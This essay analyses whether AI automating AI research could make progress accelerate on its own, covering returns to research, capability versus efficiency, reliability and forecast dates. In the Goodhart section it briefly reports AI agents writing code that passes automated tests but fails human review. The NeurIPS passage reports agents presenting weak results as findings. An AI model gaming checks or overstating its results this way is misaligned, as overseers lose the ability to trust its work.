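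The slope may be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them, so capabilities stop improving soon after compute stops growing. But they suggest past improvements may have favoured large models because researchers knew bigger training runs were coming. Researchers who expected no new chips would have looked for different improvements.

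### What spending on AI assistants implies

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the gain per point in a way that doesn't rely on staff judging their own productivity. They assume that a one-point improvement is as useful as having 15 to 30 per cent more of the old AI assistants, a range they derive from a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of the work the assistants do. If a company spends its money well, the assistants' share of research spending is a fair measure of their share of the work.

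If assistants took up 10 per cent of research spending, the gain would be only 1.5 to 3 per cent per index point. For a gain of 15 per cent, they would have to take up about half of the spending at the higher rate, and even all of it would fall just short at the lower rate. The 2023 study is old, and no company publishes the assistants' share. Still, OpenAI's 100-fold increase in six months shows how quickly this part of the loop can strengthen.

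### Why a twelvefold uplift doesn't settle it

The 12-fold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported in October 2026 doesn't show that the company has crossed the threshold, even though it is slightly above 11.7. That threshold is for a gain of 16 points, and the staff were using an unreleased model that was presumably better than Opus 4.8. If that model scored five points more than Opus 4.8, AI would have to multiply research effort by about 25 to reach the threshold. Even if research effort really rose 12-fold, the strength of the loop would then be 0.77, or only 0.38 if labour is half of research effort.

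The change in the polls is more informative. The gain that The Indian Express reported for October was double the one for Claude Mythos 5, and doubling research effort passes the threshold only if the new model is less than 4.5 points better than the old one. If Anthropic's models are improving by 28 points a year, or 1.9 times the industry's recent rate, they improve by about 7 points in three months, which is more than the threshold allows. Research effort would then have grown by about 10 per cent per point, close to the average that Cunningham and colleagues found for the earlier period. The growth would be smaller if labour is only part of research effort or if people were exaggerating more by October.

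### More capable workers and more of them

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quantifies improvements in AI's capability (the share of research tasks it can do) and efficiency (the work it does on those tasks per unit of compute). Progress keeps accelerating by itself only if both improve fast enough.

A company might have 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 2,000 more. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes almost free, but people still have to do the tasks that AI can't. Under Tadepalli's main assumptions, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort to about six times what the 1,000 people could do alone.

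If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of tasks, but the company has to spread the same chips over all of them. Even if AI can do everything, the company's total effort can never exceed that of 3,000 researchers. For progress to keep accelerating, efficiency also has to rise so that the same chips can run more AI workers.

Tadepalli calculates a return to research for each kind of improvement. He estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and research staff 2.4-fold. Converting both to continuous growth rates gives a return on efficiency of 1.07. This means each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing.

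For capability, the limit set by the tasks that only people can do has to double. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work. If people still had to do half of the work, one doubling would leave them with 20 per cent and the next with 8. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, far above 1.

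The capability figure is less reliable than it looks. Tadepalli estimated the distribution of task lengths from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and his method counts a task as one AI can do once a model succeeds half the time. At a horizon of 16 hours, this implies that AI can do about 88 per cent of research work. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led only 26 per cent of the company's research in August, although leading work is a tougher standard than succeeding half the time.

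That index gives a rough alternative to the time horizons in Tadepalli's formula. The share of work that Claude didn't lead fell from about 99 to 74 per cent in six months. Using that rate instead lowers the return on capability to about 0.8, which is too low to meet the capability condition. Six months of ratings by Anthropic's own models can't overturn his estimate, but they make it hard to be confident that the condition is met.

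The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. Half the weight goes to a study by Gundlach and others, which measured the cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they found that efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year. The other three estimates are for training and range from 1.1-fold to 2.7-fold a year. The highest of the four would give a return of 1.36 if used alone, and the lowest would give 0.1.

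### What happened in 49 per cent of simulations

To allow for this uncertainty, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times, each time drawing six inputs at random from ranges he considered reasonable.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met, so acceleration sustains itself | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
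| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. He chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, and widening just one of them would change the result. The data also come from years when people did nearly all of the research.

His model also leaves out experimental compute, which makes acceleration look easier than it may be. It treats AI's ability to choose research directions better than any person as only an efficiency gain, which could make acceleration look harder. And it assumes AI never takes over the last of the human tasks.

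The simulations are more useful for showing what researchers need to measure. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. Acceleration sustained itself in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

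Tadepalli's result is compatible with a feedback loop strength of 0.56 because the two calculations refer to different times. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the loop's strength for a period when people still did most of the research. Tadepalli calculated how strong it would be once AI could do nearly all the tasks, if past trends continued. The loop could therefore be too weak to sustain acceleration by itself now but strong enough later.

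### Earlier estimates of the return to research

Both calculations put the return to research close to 1, towards the low end of earlier estimates. The table includes estimates from a 2024 study of chess programs by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, and from separate 2025 work by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and by Ho and Whitfill. It also includes the range that Eth and Davidson gave in Forethought's 2025 report. Most of the figures come from Tadepalli's comparison.

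| Estimate | Main evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several kinds of software | None | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson, with hardware fixed | The same, adjusted | None | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
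| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Language models | 1 | None |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mostly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Eth and Davidson used a good deal of judgment to reach their range. They started from measurements such as 1.4 for image recognition and 0.8 for chess. They then allowed for up to a doubling because different kinds of software improvement multiply together, and up to another doubling because efficiency measurements miss new capabilities. Finally, they roughly halved the result for a company with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments each year.

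Many of the estimates measure research effort by the number of researchers, although experimental compute was growing faster than staff. If Tadepalli had included that compute, his return on efficiency would have fallen from 1.07 to 0.8, so the choice of what to count can move an estimate across the threshold of 1. The central estimates make a return above 1 plausible, but their agreement is weak evidence because several share this problem and some share data.

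### How long each generation takes

In Tadepalli's equations, meeting both conditions leads to infinite progress in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to achieve than economic models suggest, because each trip round the feedback loop takes time. Progress can become infinite in finite time only if the time per trip shrinks rapidly towards zero.

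Suppose each new model takes six months to build, however good its predecessor is. The first generation doubles algorithmic efficiency once, the second doubles it twice, the third four times and the fourth eight times, for a total of 15 doublings in two years. If this pattern continues, efficiency grows faster than exponentially but remains finite at every date.

Eth and Davidson think better algorithms could shorten the cycle. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to cut a two-month training run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to make a better model. It would have to do this with every generation, though, giving up some improvement each time. Crossing the threshold therefore wouldn't by itself mean an explosion within months.

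### Naam's case for a much weaker loop

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop has to become about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He charts the loop's strength with a model built by Cunningham and colleagues. Their own rough estimate is that the loop has 0.56 of the strength it needs, so it would have to become only 1.8 times stronger.

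Less generous inputs do produce a gap as large as Naam's. If the real uplift over the 16 points was twofold and labour is half of research effort, the loop has to become about seven times stronger. The spending-based method gives a gap of 5 to 10 times if AI assistants take up a tenth of research spending. Naam's number is therefore defensible on the evidence up to mid-2026, but it depends on inputs that nobody has measured well.

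A large gap could also close quickly. At the higher estimate of an index point's value, raising the assistants' share of spending from a tenth to a half would close a fivefold gap with no change in the return to research. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

His deeper objection is that AI research has diminishing returns at every step, even if AI does all of it. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But Cunningham's team and Tadepalli already allow for this in their estimates of the return to research.

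In October, Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents in parallel helps them solve many problems sooner, but that the gain on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. This is harder to account for in those models. The estimates of the return to research come from years when companies added human researchers, whose training and ideas differ. If copies of one AI model duplicate each other's work more than people do, those estimates are too high for an automated laboratory. Naam admits that there is less experimental data on this than he would like.

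The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became very good, where persistence turns up many easy discoveries that people have missed. Even if he is right, progress could surge and then slow as the easy discoveries run out.

### What METR's finding changes

All of these estimates came out before METR's report of 5 November, Tadepalli's by only nine days. The report most undermines Naam's claim that there was no sign of accelerating progress, although that claim was still consistent with the public index.

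It is much weaker evidence that the acceleration can sustain itself. METR's estimates imply that AI has recently made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast. If half of all progress comes from algorithms, algorithms must be improving 2.2 times as fast. If that speedup took 2.2 times the research effort, and the models gained about 28 index points over the year, each point added about 3 per cent to effort. If researchers duplicated so much work that the speedup took 4.8 times the effort, each point added about 6 per cent. Both figures are well below 15 per cent, though they are averages for a year in which AI's contribution was growing.

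Faster progress doesn't raise the return to research if it comes from more effort. Suppose AI labour doubles the growth of research effort at Anthropic, and efficiency then improves twice as fast. Tadepalli's figure for the return stays at 1.07, because it is the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth, and both have doubled. To show that the return had risen, METR would need to show that progress had sped up by more than effort did, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that might establish this.

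METR tentatively finds that no significant bottleneck is in sight for the next 12 months, which is more favorable to the view that the loop will strengthen. The finding bears on experimental compute, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. However, a year without bottlenecks would also fit a loop that speeds up progress and then levels off.

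A company could test the strength of the loop more directly. Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability adds to research productivity, for example by giving some teams a newer model than others. With models one point apart, the trial would have to detect a gain of 15 per cent, which is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's trials of programmers. With models five points apart, the threshold would be a 2.2-fold gain in research effort, which a much smaller trial could detect or rule out.

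## Is the ability that is improving fastest the one that human-level autonomy needs?

Most estimates of the feedback loop's strength treat AI capability as a single number, such as an ECI score. But the loop depends only on the skills that help improve algorithms. Human-level autonomous AI must also be able to negotiate, manage people and run long projects with vague goals. If those skills improve more slowly, AI research could accelerate sharply while human-level AI remained years away.

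In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, only narrow capabilities, those that help find better algorithms, contribute to further AI progress. Better algorithms improve both narrow capabilities and broad ones, which matter across the economy, but not necessarily by the same amount.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and the return to research is 1.3. As in the earlier example, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency then takes about 19 per cent less time than the last. Suppose also that every doubling adds 10 points to narrow capabilities. The first doubling adds 10 points to broad capabilities too, but each later one adds less than the one before. The last three columns of the table show points gained per month.

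| Doubling | Months it takes | Narrow | Broad, if each gain is 10% smaller | Broad, if each gain is 30% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2nd | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 5th | 1.7 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

Broad progress speeds up as long as its gains shrink by less than 19 per cent per doubling. If they shrink faster, broad progress slows down even as narrow progress speeds up.

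Cunningham and colleagues guess that the gains hardly shrink, because ECI scores have risen steadily with each multiplication of training compute. This supports their guess for the skills the index covers, but only weakly for the skills it leaves out. They also think broad gains could shrink if the data for those skills ran short.

They admit the split is too simple. Narrow progress would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and software, so it could change the world a good deal without producing human-level AI.

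### Growth spurts

AI may also help with only part of AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes whose computing costs add up. Cunningham and colleagues write the overall efficiency, A, as

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes. If both start at 2, A is 1. Suppose AI improves only the second process. Making A2 ten times higher raises A to 1.82, and making it a hundred times higher raises A to 1.98. A can never exceed 2, the value of A1, because the first process still uses as many resources as before.

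The feedback weakens long before A reaches that limit. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in A2 raises A by 0.5 per cent, but after the tenfold improvement it raises A by only 0.09 per cent. A loop that was strong enough to sustain acceleration could therefore fall below the threshold within a few doublings of A2. Progress would then depend on how fast people improved A1.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with designing new networks. But OpenAI's agents succeeded only a quarter of the time at writing inference code, even though it is fairly easy to test.

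The worst case for progress toward human-level AI is that broad capabilities depend on the discoveries AI is bad at making. Agents might then keep raising benchmark scores but contribute little to finding methods that let a model learn quickly in an unfamiliar setting. In the apple-picking model, agents face a similar limit because they can reach only the lower branches.

### Getting good at what a company can check

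In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues in detail that the gap between narrow and broad capabilities is large. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks a company that automated its research and improved its models against its own tests would get models that were superb at the tests and much worse at the work the tests represent.

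Reed starts from the claim that models get good at what they practise. Programming is unusually easy to practise because the internet contains a huge amount of code, and code is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet offers descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the job step by step. Reed compares learning a job from such material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

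Reed argues that algorithms that learn from less data, the usual proposed solution, don't help if the relevant data don't exist. He also doubts that companies can simulate the data, because automated researchers can't score a task they don't yet understand. Some of the missing information depends on how customers, voters or rivals will react, which nobody knows beforehand. He concludes that models will gain most broad skills only through slow, expensive use in the real world.

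Some evidence supports the Goodhart part of the argument, such as the software fixes that passed automatic checks but maintainers would have rejected. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a similar result from older models. METR ran an agent on a few of the real jobs from its trial of programmers, and the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review.

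Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 newsletter article, adds that AI companies spend up to millions of dollars on training data that looks almost identical to popular benchmarks, so a rising score partly reflects how hard a company worked on that benchmark. The article also predicted that AI progress wouldn't obviously accelerate. METR's findings at Anthropic count against that prediction, but only for tasks that a program or a model can grade.

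The leading AI companies sell their models to customers in many fields and can learn from some of that use, so Reed's argument is weaker against them than against a company cut off from the world. Reed accepts that they can learn this way, so his argument implies that broad progress will be slower than narrow progress, but not how much slower.

It may also set too high a standard for the data. People starting a new job have no record of doing that job either, and they usually manage by adapting old skills and learning from mistakes. So a lot depends on whether AI models can do the same.

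### The reliability gap

A system that works without human direction also has to be reliable, because nobody is there to catch its mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was nearly five hours at a 50 per cent success rate but 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

Some drop is inevitable, since longer tasks give a model more chances to fail. If Opus 4.5 had been equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 80 per cent horizon would have been about 93 minutes. The real figure was less than a third of that, so the model failed surprisingly often on fairly short tasks. The Decoder reported that its 80 per cent horizon was about the same as that of older models, although its 50 per cent horizon was a record.

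Small failure rates add up over a long project. If a project has ten stages and an agent gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the project only 11 per cent of the time, unless it notices and fixes its mistakes. At 99 per cent per stage, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

Real work may be harder still. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks are unrealistic. A program can score them all, none involves other agents, and few punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Understanding AI similarly notes that most AI benchmarks use self-contained tasks with clear goals.

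However, Witkin and Anthropic both say that the 80 per cent horizon has been growing about as fast as the 50 per cent horizon. For Opus 4.5, the gap was about 3.4 doublings. If horizons double every four months, models would reach a given task length at 80 per cent reliability about 14 months after reaching it at 50 per cent. On this evidence, the reliability gap is a delay rather than a permanent barrier. But the trend might not hold at 99 per cent reliability, and METR has far too few long tasks to measure that horizon.

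### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no score to maximise. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and chips for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper.

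The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One author called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agents had started with ideas much like the authors', but tested them on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand. When the results were disappointing, they gave up on the ideas and presented the weak negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

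The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts did. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI is better at judging research than doing it, companies could use its judgments as feedback for reinforcement learning, and research judgment would become another skill that models can practise. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

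Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. No human researchers were tested for comparison, and a good one with only six days might have failed too, since the original researchers had spent months on their questions. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions, so the failures weren't unique to Claude.

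The result is good evidence that in mid-2026 an agent could do the engineering for a research project but could not run the project well. It is weaker evidence about the pace of AI progress, because Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If most of it is raising well-defined scores, agents could fail tests like this one and still speed up AI research a great deal.

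### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's research judgment is improving. It looked at real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which was given the outcome of the session, then compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done.

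The judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time. That rose to 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had done badly, so this result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than they do. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If all research decisions resembled one of these two groups, the researchers would have to choose badly more than two-thirds of the time for Mythos Preview to match them overall. Cunningham and colleagues list the 64 per cent figure among the best evidence for acceleration, but don't mention how Anthropic selected the cases.

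The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more useful than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments. With only 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. A Claude judge may also favour answers like its own. Choosing the next step in an investigation is easier than choosing what to investigate.

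Anthropic reports a much larger improvement in coding sessions, where Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from 26 to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026, again according to a Claude judge. Here "open-ended" means that the engineer didn't know what the solution would look like. In Anthropic's example of the upgrade that crashed training jobs, nobody told Claude how to find the fault, but it was obvious when Claude had fixed it. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had to decide what counted as a good answer, and they were bad at it. TasteVal doesn't test this ability either, because its problems are easy to check.

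### Does skill at AI research transfer?

Anthropic expects that an AI able to automate AI research would have skills that carry over to the rest of science, but there is little evidence for this.

Training on one skill sometimes improves another. Interconnects reports that the developers of Tülu 3, a language model, found that a small set of data on following instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. The article calls this a lucky find, which suggests that developers can't yet count on this kind of improvement.

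Reed thinks AI companies' behaviour shows that transfer from coding to other abilities is weak. He cites Mechanize, a firm that builds training tasks for these companies, where one engineer spends about a week on a task meant to fix a single weakness in a leading model. If practice at coding improved everything else, companies would have less reason to buy such tasks. But they might still buy them if fixing a weakness directly is faster than waiting for general progress to fix it.

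### Learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy and Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, have both argued that today's models lack important abilities, such as learning on the job. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't become more skilled through its work unless someone saves notes for it or trains it again. This is a serious handicap in jobs where people spend months learning how a particular organisation works. If models could learn on the job, the lack of training data would matter much less, because they could gather the data as they worked.

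Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow automated researcher trying to raise benchmark scores could discover the missing method, an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps updating a model's weights while the model is in use. Narrow progress could then quickly become broad.

Reed also doubts this, arguing that nobody can tell which learning methods are best without a varied set of real problems to test them on. But a company could build a partial test by giving models programming languages, games and software they were not trained on, and measuring how quickly they improved. A method that did well might still fail when the task is managing a hospital, though the test would at least give automated researchers a score to raise, which is the kind of work they do best.

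Finding the right idea may be the harder problem. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from incremental work of the kind Claude does well, rather than from breakthroughs such as the transformer, which come years apart. If learning on the job needs another breakthrough, that argument gives little reason to expect Claude to find it soon. In 2025, Interconnects confidently predicted that companies would learn to keep training models while people used them, but it expected much more trouble teaching models to act in many different real-world settings, each with its own possible actions and changing conditions.

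One reader replied to Interconnects that AI systems better than people at every part of AI research would also be better at inventing new methods. This is true by definition, but it assumes that AI has already acquired the judgment that the agents in the NeurIPS experiment lacked. The reader was defending *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress. By the reader's account, even that scenario assumes that people without AI help would need about five years to get from an AI that can do all the coding to one that can do all the research. Progress in the scenario is fast because AI coders shorten those five years, not because coding and research are nearly the same skill.

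### What the newest models can do alone

METR's assessment of Anthropic, the best recent evidence, supports both sides. METR found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but saw signs that AI's autonomous role would soon grow. Infobae reports that METR thinks its estimate of the speedup could prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers, better tools and newer models, including Claude Opus 5. Those results would be more informative than another record on a coding benchmark, especially if human researchers tried the same questions with the same time and money.

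## How does a faster rate change the forecast date?

Nobody knows how long it will take for AI to do the full range of skilled mental work without human direction, but suppose it would take six more years at the pace of 2024 and most of 2025. If progress is now twice as fast and stays that way, it would take three. METR judged the speedup at Anthropic to be about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible. At 1.3 times the earlier pace, the six years would become about 4.6, and at 3 times they would become 2.

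The date comes sooner if the pace keeps rising. If it starts at twice the old rate and doubles smoothly every year, the progress made after t years, counted in years at the old rate, is

2 × (2^t − 1) / ln 2

The first year brings 2.9 years' worth of progress, and the total reaches six years' worth after about 1.6 years. If the pace instead ran at twice the old rate for one year and then returned to normal, reaching the same total would take five years.

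| Pace compared with the old rate | Wait if 6 years remain | Wait if 12 years remain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times for one year, then 1 | 5 years | 11 years |
| 1.3 times | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.4 times | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
| 2 times | 3 years | 6 years |
| 3 times | 2 years | 4 years |
| 2 times, doubling every year | 1.6 years | 2.4 years |

Someone who accepts that progress is now twice as fast could therefore expect to wait anywhere from 1.6 to 11 years. The remaining distance and whether the speedup compounds matter at least as much as today's multiplier. These two factors also interact. Doubling the distance adds three years if the multiplier stays at 2, but only nine months if it doubles every year.

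### Counting the same speedup twice

The best models have gained about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index since 2024, so six years at that pace is 90 points. If Anthropic's models now gain 28 points a year, 90 points would take them 3.2 years. The 28 points already include the speedup from AI helping with research, so dividing 3.2 by 1.9 to account for that speedup would count it twice. The error is hard to notice because the result, 1.7 years, is close to the time needed if the pace doubled every year.

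In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, corrected a related error in its model. The model treated recent progress as if people had made it alone, although AI had begun to help. It therefore underestimated how much improvement each recent gain in METR's time horizons had required. Its forecasts did include AI's help, so they put milestones too early.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) separated the trend from the extra speedup. It projected that if the length of tasks models can do doubled every 170 days, they would do month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability in four years. It expected automation to start speeding up research substantially around then, just as growth in computing power was likely to slow. METR's finding suggests that the speedup came much earlier.

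Extrapolations also depend more on the slope of a trend than on its starting point. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives an example using OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. A one-month horizon is about eight doublings away, so reaching it would take 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were half as long, it would take one more doubling, or about seven more months. If the doubling time were 89 days, as METR later estimated for the period since 2024, the original eight doublings would take less than two years.

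### If computing power grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill et al.) models horizons as growing in proportion to computing power. Under that model, a 30 per cent fall in the growth rate of compute would cut a multiplier of 2 to 1.4, and the six years of progress would take 4.3 years instead of 3.

They applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If the multiplier in the example drops from 2 to 1.4 after two years, a milestone that was six years of progress away at the start arrives five months later than it would have, and one that was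 twelve years away arrives 1.7 years later.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models use the same methods but different amounts of training compute. Horizons rose with compute at similar rates in both families, though the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. They don't consider the comparison decisive.

The forecasting model's dates are based on a seven-month doubling time, which now looks too slow. METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026, and a month of work is about 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI systems would reach one month by mid-2027, before the projected slowdown starts. Because the forecasting model leaves out labour, it can't describe a company where AI is already speeding up research. It is more useful for milestones that are still far off in 2028,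 if AI labour is a poor substitute for experiments.

### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra published a much more dramatic extrapolation the day after METR's report. If software alone doubled the overall rate of progress, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, because training compute also contributes. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how large the speedup is and how much of it is due to AI.

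She squares that range to estimate that labour must go four to nine times faster, because she assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally. After several months in which the easy discoveries have run out faster, she raises the uplift needed today to perhaps ten, in the strict sense that researchers do everything ten times as fast.

Cotra writes that if each improvement in AI speeds researchers up further, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human, so it is beyond the human-level milestone.

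In the worked example, progress starts at twice the old rate. To fit six years of progress at the old rate into one year, the pace would have to double about every four and a half months, reaching 13 times the old rate by the end of the year. If the pace instead doubled once a year, one year would be enough only if less than three years of progress at the old rate remained.

Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, though she notes that it fits the 12-fold uplift Anthropic's staff reported. The match is weak support for her figure, because the polls are unreliable and squaring magnifies any error in the first step. Cotra didn't work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that she agrees the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

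### Extrapolating coding uplift

The AI Futures Project publishes its methods in more detail. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their favourite method starts from coding uplift, which is task uplift for software engineers. They subtract 1, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, and assume the remainder grows exponentially.

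Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. On these estimates, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. If uplift was really 1.5 in August 2026, the date is only five months later, but if the doubling time is ten months, the date moves to early 2030.

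The doubling time is also the harder number to estimate. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put coding uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, which implies a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, since the first figure was a median among heavy Claude Code users and the second was a geometric mean.

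The full model also uses METR's time horizons and the revenue of AI companies, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 index points. All the methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But he and his colleagues chose the inputs, and acknowledge that they might have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

Their overall forecasts in August still differed by more than two years. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland chose a later date partly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He had also moved an earlier model's forecast for a slightly stronger milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and he now thinks 2030 was the better guess.

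Forecasts like these can change quickly. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had changed his mind about both the pace of progress and the distance left. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

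### What changed after METR's report

The group revised its forecasts again on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's figures that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4 per cent.

They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They reached this view using several methods:

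| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in research judgment, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Growing uplift from each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's index of how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff's reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

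The second row shows that a forecast can reach 2027 without compounding, based on the recent pace and the belief that AI's research judgment needs to improve only a little more.

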